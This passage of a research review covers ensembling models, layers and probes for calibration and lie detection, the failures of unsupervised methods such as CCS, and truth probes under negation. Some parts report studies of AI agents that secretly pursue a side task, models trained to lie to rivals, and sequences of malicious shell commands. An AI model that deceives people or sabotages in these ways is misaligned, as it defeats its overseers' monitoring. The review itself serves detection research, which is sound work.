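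More elaborate voting barely helped. Weighting the models by their accuracy on labelled examples raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimates each model's reliability without labels, from the pattern of agreement between models, lowered it to 70.7%. Such a method overestimates the reliability of models that share errors, because they agree with one another. Giving more weight to probes that match the consensus carries the same risk.

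*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that their errors are more strongly correlated.

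Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) got a more favorable result in *Wisdom of the Machines*, where they asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. The median of the models' guesses beat 68% of individual guesses on average. Beating typical guesses is fairly easy, because the middle of three numbers can't be further from the truth than both of the others. A single model sometimes had a lower error than the median of all three, but no model was best on every task. Sampling each model repeatedly, with more randomness, didn't significantly improve the estimates.

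### Combining layers for better confidence

EAGLE is a method for estimating how likely a model's answer is to be right from several of its layers. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, describe these steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A second prompt shows the model its answer and asks for a rating from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 9 (very likely correct).
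3. The researcher takes the hidden states from the last several layers at the position where the rating would come next. Multiplying each by the model's output matrix gives every layer its own score for each digit.
4. The researcher averages these scores across layers and turns them into ten probabilities with a softmax.
5. The confidence is the average digit, weighted by these probabilities.

For example, probabilities of 0.5 for 9, 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 5 give an average of 7.9, or 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method requires no training, though the researchers tuned its settings on separate questions.

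Xiao and colleagues tested EAGLE on two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with trivia questions (TriviaQA), school math problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving bins with more answers more weight. An ECE of 10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. These are averages over the three datasets, and "best rival" is the best of four other methods on that measure, such as agreement among repeated answers:

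| Model | ECE, EAGLE | ECE, best rival | AUROC, EAGLE | AUROC, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 12.6 | 0.616 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.1 | 9.0 | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0 | 19.8 | 0.705 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.2 | 12.4 | 0.648 | 0.578 |

Calibration improved much more than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, EAGLE's confidence for the smaller Llama model had an ECE of only 0.4 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely above guessing. ECE can be low even when AUROC is poor. If a model is right 60% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 makes the ECE zero but doesn't help identify which answers are right.

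The layers also account for only part of the gain. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama model, ECE depended on both the layers and the way of reading off the digit:

| Layers used | Most probable digit | Average digit |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 27.9 | 18.8 |
| Last several layers | 28.3 | 1.7 |

Combining layers made no difference to calibration when the confidence was the most probable digit. The model was wrong on roughly 29% of these questions, so an ECE of 28 is about what we would expect if it nearly always rated its answers 9. Averaging in the earlier layers seems to have left 9 as the top digit but moved some probability to lower digits, which corrects overconfidence. Rescaling the last layer's scores might have a similar effect, but Xiao and colleagues did not compare against it.

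Averaging the layers' probabilities instead of their scores raised ECE from 1.7 to 63.5. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to lost information, but an increase that large looks more like the result of confidences collapsing toward zero.

Combining layers didn't remove the dependence on the wording of the rating prompt. Asking the model to explain itself before giving the rating raised ECE on the trivia questions from 1.7 to 13.6. Picking the answer with the highest EAGLE confidence out of five samples raised the smaller Llama model's trivia accuracy to 74.8%, from 71.3% when using the first sample. This comparison didn't include a majority vote.

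The numerical comparison in this study is with the last layer, which need not be the best one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, included the best single layer. They gave models multiple-choice questions in many languages and recorded how much probability each layer gave to the option that the last layer chose. The "best layer" had the lowest average ECE on a separate set of labelled questions. The ensemble averaged the probabilities from every layer that was better calibrated than the last one on that set. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC:

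| Model and test | Last layer | Best layer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, exam questions | 22.4 / 0.64 | 14.3 / 0.71 | 11.8 / 0.74 |
| Aya, exam questions | 24.4 / 0.68 | 17.6 / 0.67 | 13.1 / 0.69 |
| Llama 3, reading test | 17.7 / 0.69 | 13.7 / 0.71 | 10.8 / 0.76 |
| Aya, reading test | 15.7 / 0.73 | 15.4 / 0.67 | 11.5 / 0.70 |

The ensemble beat the best layer on both measures in all four cases, lowering ECE by about 2.5 to 4.5 points. This is good evidence that combining several layers can give better confidence estimates than any single layer. It doesn't show a gain in accuracy, because the answer always came from the last layer. The AUROC comparison slightly favors the ensemble, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for its calibration. On the reading test, for example, Aya's last layer had a higher AUROC than the ensemble.

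Rescaling was sometimes more effective than combining layers. Zhou and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the last layer's confidence into the accuracy observed on labelled questions. For Aya on the exam questions, this alone lowered ECE from 24.4 to 9.2, further than the ensemble did. For Llama 3 it lowered ECE only to 20.2. Using both methods lowered ECE to 7.7 for Aya and 9.6 for Llama 3, so adding the ensemble improved on rescaling alone for both models.

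The benefit was mainly in languages other than English. In English, Llama 3's calibration improved steadily up to the last layer, so there was no better layer to add. Layers chosen using the reading test also worked well on the exam questions, which suggests that the choice doesn't depend heavily on one dataset.

### Combining probes from several layers

EAGLE and the method of Zhou and colleagues read each layer through the model's own output matrix. Probes fitted separately at each layer can pick up information that this matrix misses, but combining them has brought only a tiny gain over the best one. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers in three models and averaged the outputs from the layers that did best in cross-validation. The average beat every individual layer in all nine test conditions, but by only 0.0004 to 0.0086 AUROC. In one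 case, five neighboring layers each scored above 0.93, which left little room for improvement. The best layer was different in each model, so averaging may be more useful for avoiding the wrong layer.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) trained a probe that reads all the layers together and learns which to attend to. It reports that this probe carried over better to subjects outside the training data than the last layer's probe, the most accurate layer's probe or a majority vote across layers. The result favors learning how to combine layers over giving each layer an equal vote.

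Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared both approaches on a larger scale. They trained probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Two of their four probe types are ensembles that average the outputs of six separate probes, one for each of six layers. One ensemble uses linear probes, and the other uses small neural networks. The other two probe types read the six layers jointly.

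The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents that had secretly worked on a second task, a setting very different from most of the training data. On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four types of probe scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, the linear ensemble scored 0.89, the neural-network ensemble 0.94, and both joint probes 0.98. The joint probes were also consistently better than the ensembles at detecting when a model had followed a hint and given an answer it didn't believe.

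It's unclear how much of this advantage comes from reading the layers jointly. The joint probes also read many tokens, while the ensembles read only one, and on Kimi K3 the largest joint probe has 8.1 million parameters, compared with 43,000 for the linear ensemble. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare the ensembles with the joint probes but not with the best single layer, so their results don't show whether averaging six layers works better than using the best one.

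### Different prompts or the same prompt repeated

Using twelve different prompts should help more than repeating one prompt twelve times. Suppose that half the variance of a reading comes from the model, 30% from the prompt and 20% from random sampling. Averaging twelve readings from one prompt reduces only the sampling noise and leaves 82% of the variance. Averaging one reading from each of twelve prompts also reduces the variance between prompts and leaves 54%, including the 50% from the model, which neither method reduces.

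Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, made this comparison with models that judge whether a proof is correct. Their ensemble makes twelve calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialized prompts, such as one to check every use of a theorem or one to look for missing cases. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are favorable.

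On one dataset, the ensemble beat the best of three standard prompts for Qwen3.5-35B. It raised balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good proofs accepted and the share of bad proofs rejected, from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that got the same verdict in three separate runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%.

Repeating the best single prompt twelve times did not match the ensemble on either measure, even though Naik and colleagues chose the best voting threshold for it in hindsight. They explain that when a model is unsure about a proof, the number of favorable votes from identical prompts stays close to the threshold, so the verdict changes between runs. One long prompt containing all the instructions did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

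In an earlier stage of the project, GPT-OSS-120B was given twelve different prompts designed to find errors. It found the flaw in 137 of 140 bad proofs, counting a flaw as found if the model identified it with any of the prompts. With the strictest prompt alone, it found 108. But with some of the prompts it also rejected over a third of the correct proofs, so a single objection couldn't be enough to reject a proof.

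Diversity may not explain all of the gains. Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent refine the prompts and voting rule over 30 rounds, using proofs with known grades, so the specialized prompts may simply be better than the standard ones. The gains did carry over to three models not used in the tuning, so they aren't specific to one model. The combination that beat the best single prompt in the 2019 BERT experiments also relied on labels.

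*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) tests the effect of diversity more cleanly, though on calibration. It always used twelve outputs from Llama 2, but varied how many came from different paraphrases and how many from repeating the same one. Using more paraphrases improved calibration on every measure without reducing accuracy. More random sampling also improved calibration, but it reduced accuracy. The paper only compares ways of dividing the twelve outputs, so it doesn't show that twelve paraphrases beat the best one.

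Repetition is still worthwhile when a model's answers are noisy, as it was for Yuan and colleagues' forecasts.

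## Do combined probes find truth or another prominent feature?

Averaging many probes reduces the errors they make independently, but it doesn't help if they all measure the wrong thing. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that methods trained without labels are especially prone to this problem. CCS looks for a direction along which the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question get opposite scores, and many properties other than truth meet that condition. They conclude that such methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states, whether or not that feature is truth.

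### Why the loss can't single out truth

Take any property that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let $h(q)$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with these credences:

$$p^+ = h(q), \qquad p^- = 1 - h(q)$$

The two credences always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so both CCS losses are zero, the lowest possible value. The final reading is $\tfrac{1}{2}[h(q) + 1 - (1 - h(q))] = h(q)$, which indicates only whether the question mentions an animal.

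A second proof covers probes with less extreme credences. It starts with any probe and any chosen set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the proof replaces both credences with one minus their value, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss stays the same because the sum is 0.1 away from one in both cases. The confidence loss also stays the same in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use, which treats credences near 0 and near 1 alike. Every possible set of answers therefore has a probe that fits the objective as well as the original probe does.

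These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can pick up a property only if the hidden states represent it along some direction, and most arbitrary groupings of questions have no such direction. Among the properties that have one, the confidence loss favors those with the most variation. Schouten and Bloem measured this effect on film reviews. Probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone barely overlapped with the directions of high variation. CCS is therefore biased toward salient features, which helps it find truth if truth is the most salient one and hurts otherwise.

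### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractions to the prompts. They used three models, the largest being Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points.

One experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of half the film reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. CCS and two other unsupervised methods had judged the sentiment of the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% on the altered ones. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. A probe trained with labels still judged sentiment well, so the model's internal states still contained that information.

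A more realistic version added a person's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and after each review it stated, again at random, that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than tracking an opinion.

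In a third experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but in the example answers she was always wrong about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers. This result may not be robust, because Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, couldn't reproduce it on three other models.

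### Removing distractions by clustering

It seems odd that the added word could matter at all. Both texts in a contrast pair end with the same word, so it should cancel out when a method compares them. Laurito and colleagues explain that a model can also represent combinations of features. Suppose one number in the hidden state depends on both the answer and the added word:

| Added word | Text with "positive" | Text with "negative" |
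|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 |

With equally many reviews of each kind, the "positive" and "negative" texts each average 0, so the usual step of subtracting each group's average changes nothing. The two texts in every pair have opposite values, which is the pattern CCS is designed to find, but a probe that reads this number shows only which word was added.

The remedy is to subtract the averages within groups of similar questions:

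1. Average the two hidden states in each contrast pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out, while anything they share, such as the word "Banana", remains.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs by these averages.
3. Within each group, subtract the average of the "positive" texts from each of them, and do the same for the "negative" texts. (The method also divides by the standard deviation.)
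4. Train CCS or another unsupervised probe on the result.

In the example, the distraction has the value 1 in all the "positive" texts in the Banana group, so subtracting their average reduces it to 0. The subtraction doesn't remove truth, because the group contains both positive and negative reviews. It might remove truth too if the distraction were correlated with the right answer, because the groups would then be unbalanced.

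Laurito and colleagues tried this on Mistral 7B, an open model. The figures are percentages of correct answers about the sentiment of reviews:

| Distraction | Method | Usual averages | Averages within groups | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Top component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top component | 68 | 69 | 85 |

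Clustering recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the four cases. Alice's opinion also interfered less here than in the 2023 experiments. Only a few of the ordinary CCS probes tracked it, and most of the others performed close to chance.

Clustering didn't make the method less sensitive to the prompt's wording. On claims about common misconceptions, the top-component method was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% of the time with instructions to interpret each claim literally and avoid popular myths. Clustering left both figures unchanged. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with either prompt, so the model's hidden states held the answers in both cases, but the unsupervised method was much better at finding them when the prompt included the instructions. Farquhar and colleagues had seen a similar effect and argue that a method that detected knowledge shouldn't depend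 on such instructions.

### Models trained to give Bob wrong answers

The experiments with Alice change only the prompt. Mallen and colleagues instead trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, which tests more clearly whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output. These models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a particular kind of mistake when "Bob" appears. In addition problems, for example, they accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. Mallen and colleagues made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve datasets.

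In the main test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They measured success by the share of a performance gap that the probe closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, 0.53, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, 0.87. The best method, a labelled probe that reads both texts of a contrast pair, had an AUROC of 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%. This is good evidence that a model can keep representing the right answer while giving a wrong one, at least when it has been lightly retrained to make a particular mistake.

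CCS and the top-component method each recovered 54% when trained only on Alice's easy questions. Neither needs labels to find a direction, so both could also train on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Doing so, which should be their main advantage, lowered recovery to 15% for CCS and 36% for the top-component method, even though Mallen and colleagues used correct answers to decide which side meant "true". Mixing the two contexts may have made the difference between Alice and Bob a prominent feature.

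Mixing prompt formats was also harmful. When Mallen and colleagues gave each question one of at least ten formats at random, the share of the gap that CCS recovered on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to about zero. Ending every prompt with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", brought it back to 52%. The labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83% with mixed formats. Training on many wordings can therefore introduce a distraction. Mallen and colleagues didn't test Hess and Levine's proposal to ask every question in every format, which would let a researcher compare readings of the same question.

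In Bob's contexts, labelled probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answers. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so the labels can't determine which one a probe learns.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Probes fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC close to 0 on those with rivals in several models, meaning they ranked true and false almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation ranked them perfectly. The second group of probes also had more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but it shows that the information was present even in conversations with rivals. Labels can also fail to separate truth from likelihood.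 *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that even truth probes that carry over well to other datasets may be tracking how likely or coherent a statement is.

### A harder test for ensembles

One hope for ensembles is that truth will be among the features they find, even if it isn't the most salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Unsupervised elicitation means getting accurate judgements from a model without any correct answers to train on. The paper compares it with easy-to-hard generalization, which trains on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The easy questions were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

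They argue that earlier tests were too favorable to these methods in three ways: truth was usually the most salient feature, right and wrong answers were equally common, and every question had an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these advantages:

| Difficulty | Dataset | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Salient features | School math problems (GSM8K) with a distraction added | Pick the correct one of two solutions |
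| Salient features | Political statements (LIAR) | Judge whether a statement is true, not whether it is left-wing |
| Salient features | Comments on news sites (Civil Comments) | Judge one property, such as sexual explicitness, and ignore another, such as toxicity |
| Unbalanced data | Math solutions, from 0% to 100% of them correct | Rank correct solutions above wrong ones |
| Unbalanced data | Sequences of ten shell commands (Ctrl-Z), with 50%, 99% or 100% of them safe | Rank safe sequences above malicious ones |
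| Unanswerable questions | Math solutions mixed with political opinions | Be confident about the math and uncertain about the opinions |

The tests used versions of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained as chatbots. The tests with salient features and unbalanced math data used the 8-billion-parameter model, the test with unanswerable questions used the 70-billion-parameter model, and the test with shell commands used both. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. All the probes read the layer where CCS did best on the ordinary math problems, and finding that layer requires labels.

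### Two ways to weight the probes

Canavan and colleagues built each ensemble from 128 or 256 probes. Some ensembles used random directions, and others used the principal components of the differences between the two texts in each pair, starting with the direction of greatest variation. Each probe's sign is arbitrary, so simply adding the scores could make them cancel out.

Consensus weighting sets the signs without labels:

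1. Take a probe and use it to label every question in the training set.
2. Compare these labels with those of the ensemble built so far.
3. If they agree on more than half the questions, give the probe a weight of 1. Otherwise give it a weight of −1, which reverses its answers.
4. Add the probe to the ensemble and repeat with the next one.

The ensemble's score for a question is the weighted sum of all the probes' scores. The weights differ only in sign, so this method can make the probes point the same way but can't single out the one that tracks truth.

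Combining probes this way can amplify a distraction that most of them share. Suppose every random probe picks up a little of both Alice's opinion and the truth, in random amounts and with random signs. If the opinion is more salient, it largely determines whether two probes agree, so step 3 reverses probes until they all respond to the opinion in the same direction. The truth still enters with random signs and mostly cancels out. In an idealized case where the amounts follow a bell curve, 128 contributions of typical size 1 add up to about 102 for the opinion but only about 11 for the truth. The ensemble therefore gives the opinion about nine times as much weight as the truth, even though a single random probe gives them similar weight on average. The same process would amplify the truth if it were the most salient feature.

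Principal components behave differently because their scores are uncorrelated across the training questions. A new component will often agree with the ensemble on about half the questions, so its sign is nearly arbitrary. The components with the most variation also have the largest scores, so they dominate the sum. Canavan and colleagues tried rescaling the probes to have equal variance, but this made the ensembles less accurate on the math problems with a distraction.

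The other method, easy-to-hard weighting, uses labels from the easy questions. Each probe's weight depends on its AUROC $A_i$ for the statements about numbers:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(A_i - 0.5)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(A_j - 0.5)/0.1}}$$

Compared with a probe that performs at chance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 gets about 7 times the weight, and one with 0.9 gets about 55 times. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 gets almost no weight, although reversing its output would make it as useful as one with 0.9. Many chance-level probes can also together outweigh a good one. If one of 128 probes has an AUROC of 0.9 and the rest perform at chance, the good one gets only 30% of the total weight.

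### Salient features mislead most methods

In the math problems, the strongest distraction was a sentence that attributed the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random, to a professor. This sentence tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people regardless of the facts, and it lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and writing a solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on how salient the added feature is to the model.

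Canavan and colleagues also tried Laurito and colleagues' clustering method on the problems with a professor. It didn't noticeably improve CCS or the top-component method. Math problems may differ in too many ways to fall into neat groups by what the professor said, whereas the reviews did form neat groups by "Banana" and "Shed".

Among the political statements, truth was unrelated to political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers correctly matched leaning better than truth. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better, except those from ensembles of principal components. This exception suggests that the less salient components contained information about truth, which a method that reads only the top component would miss. Ensembles of random probes failed, as one would expect if every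 random probe picks up some of the political leaning.

The advantage didn't carry over to the news comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the principal-component ensembles matched the labels for toxicity about as well as those for sexual explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting, which uses a model's own labels as examples in later prompts, avoided this, but it had failed on the political statements. No method was reliable on both datasets, and without labels a researcher wouldn't know which to trust.

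### Unbalanced data

Unbalanced data hurt the math results less than the theory predicts. When every training solution was wrong, CCS and the top-component method did as well as on balanced data, or better, even though subtracting the averages should have removed the information about truth. When every training solution was correct, they did significantly worse, as expected. The all-wrong set may have worked because some wrong solutions look much more plausible than others, so the hidden states still vary along the truth direction after the subtraction.

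The results on shell commands were worse. GPT-4o mini had written most of the commands while either doing an assigned task honestly or trying to download and run a harmless stand-in for malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. The imbalance couldn't affect the probe trained only on statements about numbers, which reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS trained on balanced data reached 0.75 with the smaller model.

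The larger model's success is striking because comparing numbers has little to do with computer security. It suggests that some models have a fairly general truth direction that easy questions can reveal. But the dataset may contain a shortcut. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could do well by detecting which model wrote the commands.

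In a blog post about the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan and colleagues blame part of the poor performance on salient features such as the length of the answer, which caused trouble even with balanced data. They also warn that such failures could go unnoticed. For example, if people used an unsupervised method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways humans can't detect, they would have no labels to check it against.

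### Confidence about unanswerable questions

A good method should give moderate scores to claims that have no correct answer, such as an opinion on gun rights. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues compare how much the scores for math solutions, $G$, and political opinions, $P$, vary:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

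Here $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are the average scores of the two groups. The measure is 100%, the ideal result, if every political opinion gets the average math score. It is 50% if the two groups have identical distributions, and lower if the method separates math from politics. For example, if both groups have a variance of 1 and their averages are 4 apart, the measure is 10%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. If the two groups have the same average, a score below 60% means the standard deviation for political opinions is more than 80% of that for math solutions, so the methods separated opinions nearly as strongly as math solutions, or more strongly.

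The unsupervised methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly separated the math from the politics. Bootstrapped prompting classified the math well but marked all the liberal opinions as correct. An ensemble of principal components weighted by the easy questions did poorly on the math itself. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for every political opinion, did well on both the math and the politics, so the failures aren't a limitation of linear probes in general. None of the unsupervised methods is told which questions have answers, and the CCS confidence loss rewards confident answers to all of them. The test does make it unusually easy to separate math from politics, as CCS did, because math problems and political opinions look nothing alike.

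### Would more logical rules help?

Hess and Levine propose testing probes on "and" and "or" as well as "not". Farquhar and colleagues expect that extra rules would eliminate the crudest distractions. For example, a probe that detects the word "Banana" need not obey the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than "A", because the words at the ends of the three texts are unrelated.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such rules would exclude probes that track other people's beliefs. If Alice is consistent, her opinions obey the same rules as the truth, so a probe that tracks them would also have a low incoherence score. A language model is likely to represent many such sets of beliefs, because predicting internet text requires knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous individuals think. Burns had suggested that there would be only a few truth-like features, so researchers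 could check each one to find which represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that there are probably too many for that.

This remains a prediction, because their experiments tested only methods based on negation or on no logical rule, and Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency rules among the ideas they didn't test. Even if the prediction is right, labels on easy questions could rule out some alternatives, but only those that get the easy questions wrong. For example, statements about which number is larger would expose a probe that tracks Bob's faulty arithmetic, but not one that tracks the beliefs of a political group whose members compare numbers correctly.

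## Do readings from hidden states stay consistent across negation, "and" and "or"?

Training probes on logical rules makes sense only if a model's hidden states follow those rules to some extent. One way to test this is to fit a probe on simple statements, such as "Oslo is in Norway", and then apply it to their negations and to combinations of them using "and" or "or". In early experiments, probes failed badly on negation. Probes on newer models do much better, but most of the evidence concerns whether they rank true statements above false ones, which a probe can do even if its credences are incoherent.

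### The 2023 failures on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks to judge from a model's hidden states whether a statement is true. They used LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model that Meta released in 2023, and statements on seven topics. They trained each probe without one topic, tested it on that topic, and then tested it on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

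| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts | Other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated science facts | Other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated science facts | All topics and negated company statements | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated company statements | Other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
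| Negated company statements | All topics and negated science facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negated science fact only when it was wrong about the original, which is about 18% of the time. A probe that marked every negated sentence false would be right about half the time. The actual scores, 37% to 41%, fall between these, so neither behavior alone explains them. Accuracy rose only slightly above chance when the training data also included negated statements about another topic and the original version of every test statement.

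CCS also failed, though in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on sentences paired with their negations. The loss was very low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At layer 56, a small neural network trained with the CCS loss had learned to detect negation, giving affirmative sentences an average credence of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, whether or not they were true.

Subtracting each group's average from the hidden states should have prevented this. It largely would for a linear probe, because the average score before the sigmoid becomes the same in both groups, but a neural network can still use other differences between the groups. However, the linear probes were no more accurate.

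The probe's credences in a sentence and its negation sum to almost exactly one, so they are nearly coherent under negation, but they contain almost no information about truth. Checking other rules would expose the problem. For example, the probe would presumably give a credence of about 0.99 to both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden", which can't both be true.

### Is the model, the layer or the probe to blame?

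These results are now mainly of historical interest, because probes on later models often handle negation well. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault was in the model more than in the probes. They used statements on six topics: animals, cities, chemical symbols, general facts, inventors and Spanish translations. For each topic, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

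| Model | Successful topics, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, with or without chat training | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, with or without chat training | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with or without chat training | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with chat training | 6 |

Bao and colleagues tried four kinds of probe, including logistic regression and a small neural network. From the chat version of Llama 2 13B onward, the choice made almost no difference. Since simple probes worked on the most capable model, they conclude that weaker models don't represent truth consistently enough for any probe to find. To check that the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves, they also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. AUROC on statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

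An AUROC of 0.55 would have counted as success, which is a low bar. The readings also came from only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B this was layer 12 of 32, which *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* suggests is a poor place to test negation.

That paper distinguishes two directions in the hidden states of the same model's chat version. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other also separates them when they are affirmative, but reverses true and false when they are negated. At layer 7, the second direction accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the first for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about a third, and in later layers the first dominates. This explains why probes on early layers reversed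 true and false on negated statements while those on middle layers did not.

Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attribute to the model may therefore come from probing too early a layer. The test across layers used only statements about cities, so it can't show how many of the failures do. If someone combined probes from every layer, an incoherence score could in principle reveal the early layers' errors, because the probes from those layers would give similar credences to a statement and its negation.

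### Conjunctions, disjunctions and questions

Bao and colleagues next trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using affirmative and negated statements, then tested the probes on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. The probes did worse on "or" than on "and" for three topics, possibly because "or" is harder for the model to evaluate.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also reports good transfer from single facts to two facts joined by "and". Transfer was poor for counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these, compared with 0.82 for one trained on lists of five. A counting statement is logically equivalent to a long combination of "and", "or" and "not", so success with two-part sentences doesn't guarantee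 success with longer ones.

Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the best direction for simple facts, negations and conjunctions, turning it almost at right angles to the original. A probe fitted to one prompt format may therefore be unsuitable for another, even when the statement is the same.

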